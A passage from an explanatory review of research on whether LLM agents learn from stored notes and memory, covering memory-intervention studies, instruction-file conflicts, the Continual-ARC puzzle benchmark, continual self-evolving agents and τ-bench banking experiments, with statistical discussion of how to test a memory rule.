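where *k* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of runs of each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With *ρ* = 0.5, the hundred runs are worth about 18. Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel out, but the rule may still help more on some tasks than on others.

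Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein had 85 test cases from only 15 tasks. They also tested rules picked by a search program, which scored 0.580, almost as high as the correct rules. When they allowed for the grouping of cases into tasks, the uncertainty range for the difference ran from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.21. They rightly say only that they detected no loss, since the range doesn't rule one out.

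Repeated runs of one task in this shop are the right test if the team only wants to know about that task. They are misleading as evidence for a claim about the agent's work in general.

### Transcripts and lessons in four agent systems

The broadest study of this kind is *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026). "Faithful" here means that an agent's decisions depend causally on the stored experience it receives. The researchers changed that experience in four systems with frozen models. ExpeL retrieves both transcripts and general insights, while ReasoningBank retrieves only condensed lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps heuristics, partial solutions and pieces of code, and revises them after each problem. G-Memory is a shared store for a team of agents.

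The study used ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion weights. It covered nine test environments, though not with every system:

- four sets of knowledge questions: HotpotQA, FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and the physics and engineering part of MMLU-Pro
- two sets of mathematical problems: the AIME 2024 competition and the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers
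- three environments in which the agent acts: the ALFWorld household, the WebArena websites and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The researchers deleted the raw transcripts but kept the words introducing them, shuffled the steps within each transcript, or substituted transcripts from unrelated tasks. For condensed lessons, they deleted the lesson but kept its introduction, substituted unrelated content, corrupted parts of the lesson, or replaced all of it with meaningless symbols. In separate runs, they removed the introduction along with the transcripts or lessons.

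In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, interfering with the transcripts usually hurt performance, while interfering with the lessons made little difference. The contrast was especially clear for G-Memory on the largest Qwen3 model in ALFWorld, where the success rate was 78.4% with everything intact. Replacing the reference transcripts with irrelevant ones lowered it to 47.8%. Replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%, a difference of one task out of 134. ExpeL showed the same contrast on six Qwen3 models of different sizes, though the larger models succeeded more often.

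With ReasoningBank, removing the lessons reduced success in all four WebArena sections tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and even rows of symbols did about as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Two Qwen3 models also showed little consistent harm from these changes. In terms of the equation above, nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the presence of a lesson rather than its content.

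The corruption was milder than the word suggests. In the paper's example, a lesson for HotpotQA tells the agent to look up the exact name when search results conflict. The corrupted version replaces a few words with error markers but keeps that instruction, and any competent reader could follow it. The paper also describes reversing causal relations as a form of corruption, which would be a harder test. However, the result also rests on interventions that replaced the lessons with irrelevant ones or with symbols, which left nothing of the original to follow.

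Chance is another possible explanation. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests of ReasoningBank, its lessons added about eight points. Detecting a gain that small takes about 560 independent tasks in each condition, according to the formula for sample size. The four WebArena sections have between 106 and 187 tasks each. A loss of a few points in one section could easily go unnoticed, but it would be surprising if a large effect went unnoticed by chance in all four.

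### Why a corrupted lesson may do little harm

The researchers propose three causes. One is that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the task. They looked at tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures by type. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, the lesson distracted the agent from its goal in 45.2% of these failures, led it to rely on wrong assumptions about the site in 32.3%, and led it to a hasty conclusion in 22.6%. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 79.2%.

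In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back for a cancelled order, including shipping. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, took a total from the list of orders and gave the wrong amount. Without the lesson, it opened the cancelled order and found the right figure, $365.42.

These failures count against the claim that agents ignore condensed lessons, because this agent failed by following one. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on about as many others, replacing them all with symbols will hardly change the average success rate, even though the agent was using them. *Delivered, Not Used* found similar cases by examining individual runs. Of the 383 runs in which the agent made good use of its memory, 89 still failed. To detect this dependence, the researchers would have to compare what the agent did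 on each task, as the web shop's team does when it records the first command.

Another proposed cause is how models process long inputs. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the input by calculating how sensitive the output was to small changes in it. In ExpeL, the condensed lessons had little influence, the transcripts had somewhat more, and the agent's record of its current task had the most. But the researchers calculated this only for the last action in each task. The migration rule matters before the first test run, so it might well have little influence on the last action even if it had shaped the session from the start.

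The third cause is that the model may already know enough. To test this, the researchers ran ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two further sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, which require the model to combine several facts. The table gives the number of exactly correct answers.

| What the agent received | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
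| Everything intact | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Transcripts emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Transcripts shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Irrelevant transcripts | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Irrelevant lessons | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Symbols instead of lessons | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

On these questions, the transcripts did not matter either. The smaller model scored 44 on Musique with symbols and 37 with real lessons, but a gap of seven in a hundred could easily be due to chance. The table supports the third cause. It also shows why the screening step matters, because on tasks where the intact store adds nothing, we can't tell from an intervention whether the agent would use its documents when it needed them.

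These explanations partly overlap with three other readings of the main result. One is that the lesson may have been redundant, because a system such as ExpeL also retrieves transcripts that may show what the lesson says. Withholding both the lesson and the transcripts would test this. ReasoningBank has no transcripts, so its lessons would have to repeat what the model learned in training, but then it is puzzling that removing them hurt performance.

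The lesson may instead have been too vague to change anything. One of ExpeL's insights is to refine a search by adding context when the results are wrong, which a capable model would probably do anyway. If so, we have little reason to expect the migration rule to be equally ineffective, because it specifies which script to run and when.

Or the lesson may have worked only as a reminder to be careful. This explanation fits ReasoningBank best, since telling a model that useful experience follows could make it more deliberate even if what follows is just symbols. The team could add a seventh version of the project file that says only "check your work carefully". If that version worked as well as the real rule, they would know that the rule had only reminded the agent to be careful and had taught it nothing about the database.

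### Rules that agents follow closely

Other experiments have found that behaviour depends strongly on content. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an agent attempted 30 tasks and succeeded 23.0% of the time with no stored skills, 40.0% with useful ones and 20.0% with harmful ones written for the same purposes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) interrupted agents partway through long tasks and changed their saved notes. Success fell by 14.1 points on average when the researchers blanked the notes, and by 11.5 when they substituted notes of the same length from another task. Those agents had received extra training in using their notes, so the result may not hold for an ordinary frozen model.

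*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the opposite-rule version. Xu and Wu built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as two ways of printing messages. For each pair of conventions, they also swapped which one the file asked for and which one the code used, so a model's own preference could not favour the file overall. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, starting from a fresh copy each time. The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%).

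Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a written rule and a code example. They first established what agents did by default, then gave them a project whose code consistently used one style and asked for a new feature in the other style. Without guidance, the agents produced working code in the new style in none of 60 attempts. They did so in 38 attempts with a code example and in 59 with a written rule that said it took priority.

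So a short rule can influence an agent more than an example does, the reverse of the pattern in ExpeL. The most likely reason is that these rules were specific and the researchers scored the exact choice each rule named, whereas ReasoningBank used general advice and scored whether a long task succeeded. Agents may also treat a user's instruction differently from a report of past experience. The migration rule came from experience, but the agent stored it as an instruction, so its effect should be more like that of the rules in these two experiments.

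Condensing an agent's past experience can also help. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with condensed skills and 55.9% with memories closer to the original transcripts. The skills helped mostly by giving the agent a procedure to follow, and only 4.5% of the time by supplying missing knowledge.

An agent may still not follow a given line. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that coding agents follow the instructions in project files more often than not, but tend to follow any given instruction either consistently or almost never. The web shop's team therefore can't learn much about their own rule from an average over many rules. What the agent would do without the rule also matters, so *Harness-IF* (2026) labels each test rule as agreeing with, opposing or neutral to that behaviour. The migration rule is a good one to test because the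 model rarely follows it without being told.

### Dependence is necessary but not enough

If an agent acts the same way whatever a line in a document says, it can't have learned that behaviour from the line's content. The test has to use tasks where the information matters, with no second copy elsewhere in the store, or the agent's dependence on the line may not show. An agent that fails the test may still have learned in another way, for instance if the part of the system that selects documents was trained.

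Dependence on the documents isn't enough for learning, because very simple programs have it too. A web browser that reads its colours from a settings file depends completely on the contents of that file, and nobody would say that it has learned the colours. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment depended heavily on their files and often wrote worse code as a result. An agent that follows every line it reads will also follow lines that are out of date or were written by a stranger. Obeying the rule in the web shop also doesn't show that the agent can apply it to fresh instances or held-out tasks, which need separate tests.

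### Erasing a technique from an agent's notes

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran a withholding test on notes that agents had written for themselves. They had a coding agent, Eko, control a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. They set it no task and only invited it to be curious and explore. Every hour, the program reset the island and started a new session but kept the agent's notes. Thirteen copies of Eko, running on Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed weights, each spent thirty hours there.

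Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces new blocks. Twelve blocks are enough for only two towers five blocks high, so building more requires new blocks. When the researchers later gave agents an hour to build such towers, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of thirteen agents that had never been on the island.

The researchers then took one experienced agent and erased every mention of the rock technique from its notes. Over five runs, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, the number it could build without new blocks. Its scores on three other tasks did not change. This is evidence that the notes did more than prompt the agent to take care, because losing a general prompt should have affected the other tasks too.

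Removing notes sometimes improved an agent's performance. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this note. When they erased a third agent's notes on how to throw while jumping, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But in a different task it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to carrying them.

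The researchers selected three agents and ran each version five times on each task. With so few runs, a difference can be significant at the 1% level only if every run of one version beats every run of the other. The researchers made twelve comparisons, so one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance. The fall from six towers to two is more convincing because it matches what we would expect from the supply of blocks.

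Someone who thinks learning requires a lasting internal change can count this result against learning, because the skill disappeared when the notes were erased. But if the notes count as part of the agent, erasing them only shows where the skill was stored, and the result is evidence that the agent had acquired something it could use.

Deleting the technique from the notes can't show how it got there. If a researcher had typed it into the file of an agent that had never seen the island, deleting it would presumably have had the same effect. The case for learning therefore also needs the record of the thirty hours, in which the agents found the technique without anyone telling them, and the comparison with agents that lacked the experience. A further test would be to return the edited agent to the island for another thirty hours. If it found the technique again and wrote it down, that would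 be evidence that the agent can learn and not just that it had a useful note.

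## Testing whether past experience helps with new cases

An agent may follow its documents closely and still gain nothing from them on a new case. To test whether the migration agent's experience carries over, the web shop's team can let it work for a few weeks, stop it from changing its store, and then give it two kinds of new work. Fresh instances are new cases of a kind of task the agent has already met, such as another change to the database's structure. Held-out tasks are of a kind it has never met, such as work on a project where somebody has to rebuild a search index before running the tests.

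The team runs the same model on all of these tasks, both with the store and in the reset condition. Apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the agent's experience.

They also need to compare the agent with a replay baseline, a short program that saves every example the agent has seen, word for word, and puts the examples back in the input whenever the same kind of task returns. It draws no lessons from them. In the web shop, it would paste Monday's transcript into Tuesday's input. If the agent's own notes help no more than these saved examples, writing them added nothing to a plain record, even if the agent does better than it would with an empty store. On held-out tasks, the baseline has nothing to replay, so any gap between it and the reset condition is a rough estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

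### Puzzles that come back

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a benchmark of this kind in *Continual-ARC*. Its tasks are ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle gives examples of one coloured grid turned into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. The rules draw on simple notions such as objects and counting, so knowledge of a profession or a programming project doesn't help.

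The agent works through a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times with a new grid, so no saved answer fits. A rule typically returns after about five puzzles, but the longest gap is 141. Every puzzle starts a new conversation. The agent sees a label for the rule, so it knows when an old rule has come back. In this respect the benchmark is easier than the web shop, where nobody labels a failed test run as another case of the database problem.

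The test penalizes the agent for using feedback, adding one point for each example it asks for and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each. If the agent never solves the puzzle, it receives the full 16 points. An agent that asks for two examples, gives one wrong answer and then gets it right receives 3 points, or about 19% of the maximum.

Lenton and colleagues measure learning during the stream as a share of what a perfect memory would save:

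$$\text{share learned} = \frac{\text{reset cost} - \text{learner's cost}}{\text{reset cost} - \text{perfect-memory cost}}$$

An agent with perfect memory uses as much of its budget as the reset agent when it first meets a rule, and none when the rule returns. Suppose, in a shorter stream, each rule came up three times and the reset agent used 60% of its budget each time. An agent with perfect memory would use 60%, then 0%, then 0%, for an average of 20%. If the real agent averages 45%, its share learned is (60 − 45) / (60 − 20) = 0.375. If each rule came up eight times instead, the agent with perfect memory would average 7.5%, and a real agent that still averaged 45% would have a share learned of 0.29. A negative share means the agent did worse with its store than without it.

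After the stream, the researchers stop the agent from learning and give it two tests. One has 100 fresh instances of the 25 known rules, and the other has 100 puzzles whose rules were not in the stream. For each test they report:

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{\text{reset cost} - \text{learner's cost}}{\text{reset cost}}$$

An agent could in principle save something useful for the unseen rules, because the puzzles share parts. The software that generates the stream's puzzles builds every rule from one library of 160 small functions, such as shifting an object or filling cells. Programs written with the same library can also solve some puzzles with unseen rules.

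### What each kind of memory saved

The table shows the share saved, with 95% intervals, for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. The replayed examples and automatically saved programs are baselines that ran without an agent program. The other systems ran in prime-agent, a publicly available program that lets an agent keep notes between sessions. "Guidance" means people told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and run it when the rule appeared again.

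| What the system kept | Model | Known rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, replayed word for word | Qwen | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Examples, replayed word for word | GLM | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Examples and a checked program per rule, saved automatically | Qwen | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Examples and a checked program per rule, saved automatically | GLM | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
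| The agent's own notes, as shipped | Qwen | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| The agent's own notes, as shipped | GLM | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| The agent's own notes, with guidance | Qwen | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| The agent's own notes, with guidance | GLM | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Notes written by GLM, no guidance | Qwen | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |
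| Notes written by GLM, guidance for both | Qwen | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | Qwen | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

Replaying examples saved roughly 40% on known rules because the solver didn't have to obtain the same examples again. Neither agent, as shipped, saved as much with the notes it kept. GLM did somewhat better when the researchers repeated its stream. Over three runs, it saved 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) on known rules, still about half of what replay saved.

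The results during the stream were similar. The share learned was 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) for GLM with guidance, 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) for Qwen with trained weights, and −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) for Qwen with its own notes as shipped.

A large share saved doesn't mean the agent is good at the task. Training cut Qwen's use of the budget on known rules from 84.0% to 36.0%, a saving of 48 / 84 = 0.57. GLM used only 21.8% in the reset condition, with nothing stored. GLM is the better choice for someone who just wants the puzzles solved, although the trained Qwen learned more.

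### Why the agents' own notes did so little

By the end of its first stream, GLM had saved what it needed in 106 notes, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. But prime-agent listed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle, and it chose them before showing the agent which rule was coming. GLM returned 154 times to a rule it already had a note about, and the list included a note about that rule only 40 of those times.

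On those 40 returns, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it solved 108 and used 23.7%, almost the same as the 24.7% it used on returning rules in the reset condition. The notes weren't assigned at random, so the 40 puzzles may have been somewhat easier. Still, the gap suggests that the notes were good but the retrieval was poor.

Lenton and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, in three agent programs, and each program failed at a different point. In prime-agent, the model never saved anything where later sessions could find it. In hermes-agent, it loaded its saved skills on almost every return, but they were mostly general advice and did not reduce the work of solving the puzzles. In openclaw, the step that should have moved notes into long-term memory never moved any. When the researchers asked the model to save as much as it could, openclaw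 wrote 84 notes at the highest effort setting they tried, but on 131 later returns it read a note about the current rule only once.

With guidance, GPT-6 Luna at this setting saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on known rules in all three programs. The reset condition included the same guidance, so the saving came from what the agents had kept from earlier puzzles. People had told them, through the guidance, what to keep and where to look for it. An agent that seems unable to learn from experience may therefore need only a better routine for storing and finding information. The guidance didn't help Qwen, which often failed even to produce a reply that the program could read as an action.

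### Documents against weights on unseen rules

Only training clearly helped Qwen with unseen rules. Qwen attempted each puzzle itself, and at every step GLM wrote the reply it would have given in the same position. The researchers then adjusted a small set of weights added to Qwen to make replies like GLM's more likely. After this training, Qwen solved 49% of the unseen puzzles, up from 19%.

Poor retrieval doesn't explain why documents failed to do the same. In a further test, the researchers put all 71 files that GLM had stored into Qwen's input for every puzzle, so it didn't have to retrieve any. The saving on known rules rose to 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72), about as much as with training, but the saving on unseen rules was 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07).

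The content of those files might explain this, since most of them held programs or examples for one particular rule. The researchers told GLM to build a library of small reusable functions, but 21 of the 25 programs it saved just called a function that contained the whole solution to one puzzle. They then gave GLM 131 of the functions from which the stream's rules are built. GLM used them in at most 36 of 400 attempts on a test, and there was no measurable saving on unseen rules, at −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04). GLM made little use of general functions, so these tests don't show what a model that did use them would gain.

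The gain from training also had several causes. Untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles inside prime-agent, but 31 in a plain loop without tools, so it partly learned how to operate the agent program. GLM had also read a page of advice on how to play. Giving untrained Qwen that page saved 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) on unseen rules. Training saved a further 0.19 (0.13 to 0.26), so most of the gain went beyond the effect of the page alone.

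But the comparison between documents and weights was very uneven. Training used 21,047 of GLM's replies, totaling 21.3 million text fragments, while the 71 files contained about 89,000. So the result shows that a large amount of a stronger model's reasoning, trained into weights, transferred better than a folder of its finished programs, but not that weights would do better given the same information.

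The result also doesn't show that Qwen could have trained itself. When it was trained only on the outcomes of its own attempts, progress stalled after a few early wins. This complicates the view that weight training is learning from experience and note-taking is only record-keeping, because the successful training relied on a teacher, while GLM wrote its own notes after its own mistakes.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and most of its tests used fairly small models on the easiest of the three ARC puzzle sets. It also had only one training run for each number of users. In early results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro saved 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) on known rules with stored programs and nothing on unseen rules. The researchers have not yet trained weights on that set.

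A frozen model with a store may still transfer something to new cases. Over the three runs and many repeated tests, GLM with its own notes saved 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) on unseen rules. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

### Evidence for retrieval and for combining it with training

Retrieval does better in other comparisons. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave a frozen model, Qwen 2.5-7B, whole transcripts of similar tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld. It completed 83.6% of the tasks with the transcripts and 29.9% without them. Previously reported scores for more elaborate memory systems with the same model ranged from 34% to 43%. Those figures come from different papers with different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to test any memory system against plain replay of transcripts.

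A model trained without retrieval scored 94.1%, higher than the frozen model with transcripts. But ALFWorld's standard test uses new tasks of the same types as those in training. For a harder test, Ferraz and colleagues trained models on easy types of task and kept hard types for evaluation. They also trained models with retrieved transcripts in the input, so that the models could learn to use them. They report that this substantially improved performance on the hard types, and that the models still did well on the easy ones.

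Combining these methods looks promising because training could teach the model the general skill of using records well, while the store supplies the details of a particular task. However, the method assumes that someone can first collect a few transcripts of the hard tasks, so the store contains examples of tasks the model was never trained on. In the puzzle benchmark, the unseen rules were in neither the training data nor the store. The transcripts also came mainly from a scripted expert, so the agent was mostly using another system's experience rather than its own.

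Some further evidence comes from a 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite when they argue that a store is only a memo. The study tested ideal retrieval, where the right past episode is always in the input. Xu and colleagues take the result to mean that retrieval can bring out abilities the model already has in its weights. If so, an agent may fail on a new task because it didn't find the relevant experience, as GLM often failed to find its notes.

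ParamMem (Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports the other side. It compared agents that stored reflections on their own experience in documents with agents that had those reflections trained into their weights. According to Xu and colleagues, the trained agents did better, and their advantage was larger on types of question they had not seen before. Xu and colleagues treat this as an indication rather than a general result, because the comparison did not match the agents' computing use in every respect. They also cite Ovadia and colleagues (2024), who found retrieval particularly effective for supplying facts. A rule such as "run the migration script before the tests" depends on a local fact about one database, so retrieval may suit it better than training.

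### When experience makes other tasks worse

The team should also repeat its tests over time, because new experience can undo old gains. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained agents on one group of tasks after another and kept testing them on separate tasks from every group. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights, but they stored experience differently. ReasoningBank retrieved the saved lesson that best matched the current request. GEPA rewrote a section of the instructions that the model read for every task. Meta-Harness could rewrite the instructions, the notes and the agent program.

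By the end, success rates had risen by an average of 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. The test tasks were different from the training tasks, so the gains are some evidence that stores help with new cases. But when the groups were three databases with different contents, none of the methods gained more than 0.3 points overall.

The hardest case involved requests that looked alike but needed opposite responses. The agent had to ask for necessary details that users left out of the first group of requests, but it lost marks for needless questions in the second group, where users gave all the details. Training on the first group raised GEPA's success there by 15.5 points. Only 2.5 points of that gain remained after training on the second, because GEPA had rewritten its instructions so that the agent would act without asking.

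ReasoningBank kept all its lessons, but its gain also fell, from 12.5 points to 4.5. By then, 52% of the requests with missing details retrieved a lesson from the other group. The average similarity between a request and its nearest match (where 1 means identical direction) was about 0.84 both within and between the groups, so no similarity cut-off could have separated them.

Experience can also make an agent worse at tasks it has not reached yet. After training only on database questions, GEPA scored 6.8 points below its starting level on the requests with missing details. The agent now had instructions from GEPA to explore with its tools, so it looked things up when it should have asked the user.

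Chen and colleagues did not train any weights, so their results can't show whether stores forget more than trained models do. Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting with any method in the puzzle benchmark, but their trained student kept practising on all its earlier puzzles. Every agent also received labels identifying the rule it faced, so the conflict between similar requests could hardly arise.

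### A fairer comparison of documents and weights

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle more of this question. An agent works for many sessions on jobs that each involve one concept. It then gets jobs that combine two or more concepts in ways it has not seen. In the web shop, the agent might first change the orders module and the discounts module in separate jobs, then later change both in one job.

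The researchers would run four versions of the agent, all starting from the same model:

- one retrieves raw records of earlier jobs
- one retrieves condensed rules
- one has its weights trained on the experience
- one combines retrieval with training

The researchers give all four versions the same number of examples and match them on computation, amount of text processed, response time and storage. They report each version's results with everything available, and again with the relevant record or rule withheld.

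The scores with the record or rule withheld matter mostly for the trained versions, because training may have produced little that lasts or transfers. Comparing raw records with condensed rules also shows whether condensing the records improves on replaying them.

Matching the costs is hard because training is paid for once, while notes add to the cost of every session. For one user, Lenton and colleagues estimate about $1,182 for training and $71 for the teacher's replies. If retrieved notes instead added five cents to each session (an invented figure), training would be cheaper only after about 25,000 sessions. A cost-matched comparison could therefore favour documents for a small web shop and trained weights for a service with millions of users.

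Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false for any domain where a frozen system consistently matches one that can update its weights, when both have the same experience and resources and are tested on new combinations. Retrieval might be enough in such a domain, which would be consistent with their theorem about stored pairs.

A practical test would need a definition of "matches". Researchers need roughly 740 independent tasks for each version to estimate the difference between two versions to within 5 percentage points, if both succeed about 60% of the time.

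Xu and colleagues also hold that a frozen model's weights stay the same. No result could refute this, but an experiment could show how much it matters. They have not run that experiment. The puzzle benchmark covers parts of it but does not test the effect of weights alone, because the trained student kept its store and received far more information than the agents with notes.

### From results to verdicts

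We can combine this test with the earlier one, in which the team changed what the documents say. We assume the agent wrote the documents from its own experience, and we judge the agent and its store together except where the table mentions the model alone. "Gain" means an improvement over the reset condition that is too large to attribute to chance.

The table omits the replay baseline because failing to beat it doesn't change any of these conclusions. An agent that reads its own saved transcripts may have learned by most of these definitions, even if condensing the transcripts into rules would have added nothing. The baseline matters for deciding whether the agent's own lessons caused any improvement.

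The kind of gain matters most for the knowledge-level definition, which separates new knowledge from faster use of old knowledge. In the puzzle benchmark, an agent that solves a returning puzzle without asking for an example already has information it previously had to use points to get. On puzzles with unseen rules, an agent may save points just by using each example better, which could be a gain in skill without new facts.

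| Definition of learning | Behaviour ignores the content; no gain | Behaviour follows the content; gain on fresh instances only | Behaviour follows the content; gain on held-out tasks too | Gain on both remains with the store withheld | Behaviour follows the content; results get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement at a task | No | Yes, for known kinds of task | Yes, for new kinds as well | Yes, for new kinds as well | No |
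| Change in behaviour due to regularities in the environment | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting internal change that transfers | No | No for the model alone; with the store, retention but little transfer | No for the model alone; yes with the store | Yes, even for the model alone | No for the model alone; with the store, a lasting but harmful change |
| Generalisation from a sample (PAC) | Not shown | Yes for known kinds of task, if errors are rare enough | Yes for new kinds as well, if errors are rare enough there | The same | No |
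| New knowledge (knowledge level) | Not shown | Yes, if the agent could not have worked it out | Yes for any new facts; better use of old ones doesn't count | The same | Doubtful, as the agent may have acquired a false belief |
| Retrievable representation of past interactions | Doubtful, as the agent may never find or use what it saved | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained weights count as a representation | Yes |

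## Whether effective behaviour is enough

The web shop's team could run all of these tests and still disagree about whether the agent had learned, because they might start from different definitions. A manager could reasonably ask why anyone needs to pick one. She wants the tests to pass and the customers' orders to stay intact, and she can check both without a theory of learning. Her argument has four steps:

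1. People classify an agent as a learner or a pattern matcher in order to predict it and decide what to let it do.
2. What they need to predict is its behaviour.
3. They can measure its behaviour directly.
4. So the label adds nothing.

### Turing, the pragmatists and "prosaic" continual learning

Alan Turing made a similar move in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can find out how well a machine does by playing the game. Block's lookup machine was a reply to this approach, since it would do well without any intelligence. But the manager claims only that she doesn't need to know whether her agent is intelligent.

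The pragmatists, a group of American philosophers, had already argued that a dispute is idle if nothing practical depends on it. William James gave an example in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "goes round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once we say which we mean, there is nothing left to argue about. The dispute about whether the migration agent learned looks much the same.

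In 1878 Charles Peirce, who founded pragmatism, imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He thought that calling it hard or soft was just a choice of words. By 1905 he had changed his mind and counted it as a real fact about the diamond that it would have resisted pressure. On his later view, the practical difference includes what an agent would do in situations that nobody has tried.

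A version of this argument appears in current online debates about continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill after release. Supporters of "prosaic continual learning" say that an agent which manages its own notes well can get most of the benefit without any theoretical breakthrough. They suggest that developers extend their existing training by giving a model a task, letting it write notes, giving it another task with those notes, and rewarding it for success on both. This would train the skill of taking notes into the weights before release, while the content of the notes stayed outside. Supporters can also expect researchers to find better ways of updating weights, but they think agents can get most of the benefit without waiting for them.

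### How much stored experience can help

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured what a store adds for an agent that can already search all the relevant documents. They used the banking tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents, and makes changes in a bank's database. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and only one task needs a model as judge.

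The agent, running on the frozen model Mistral Large, attempted every task four times under each of three conditions. In the baseline, it could search the policies but kept nothing between attempts. In the second condition, the researchers told it after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and it wrote a lesson from the result. In the third, they also gave it the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

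The baseline agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The agent succeeded in 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections, about 2.6 times the baseline rate. Of the 84 tasks the baseline never solved, the agent solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Even someone who cares only about effectiveness has to decide how to measure it. On the benchmark's strictest measure, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts, Mistral Large scored 3.1% in every condition. An agent that fails a task once and then solves it three times has improved, but this measure still counts the task as a failure.

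One objection is that the agent was given the answers and then tested on the same tasks. Tablan and colleagues reply that the store holds general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and that the simulated customer behaves differently each time. They add that each model did better with the store that the other had built. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's. This last point is weak evidence against the objection, because saved answers would also help another model on the same tasks.

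Their schedule provides a better test because the agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any. By the end of the first round, its store held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet in that round it solved only 9 tasks with corrections, compared with 6 in the baseline, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lessons helped with repeated tasks but did not measurably help with new ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. Improvement on repeated tasks might still be enough for a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems.

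All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The automatic grading leaves little room for favouritism in the scores, but they ran each condition only once. Their feedback was also always correct, while feedback from a real bank would sometimes be wrong.

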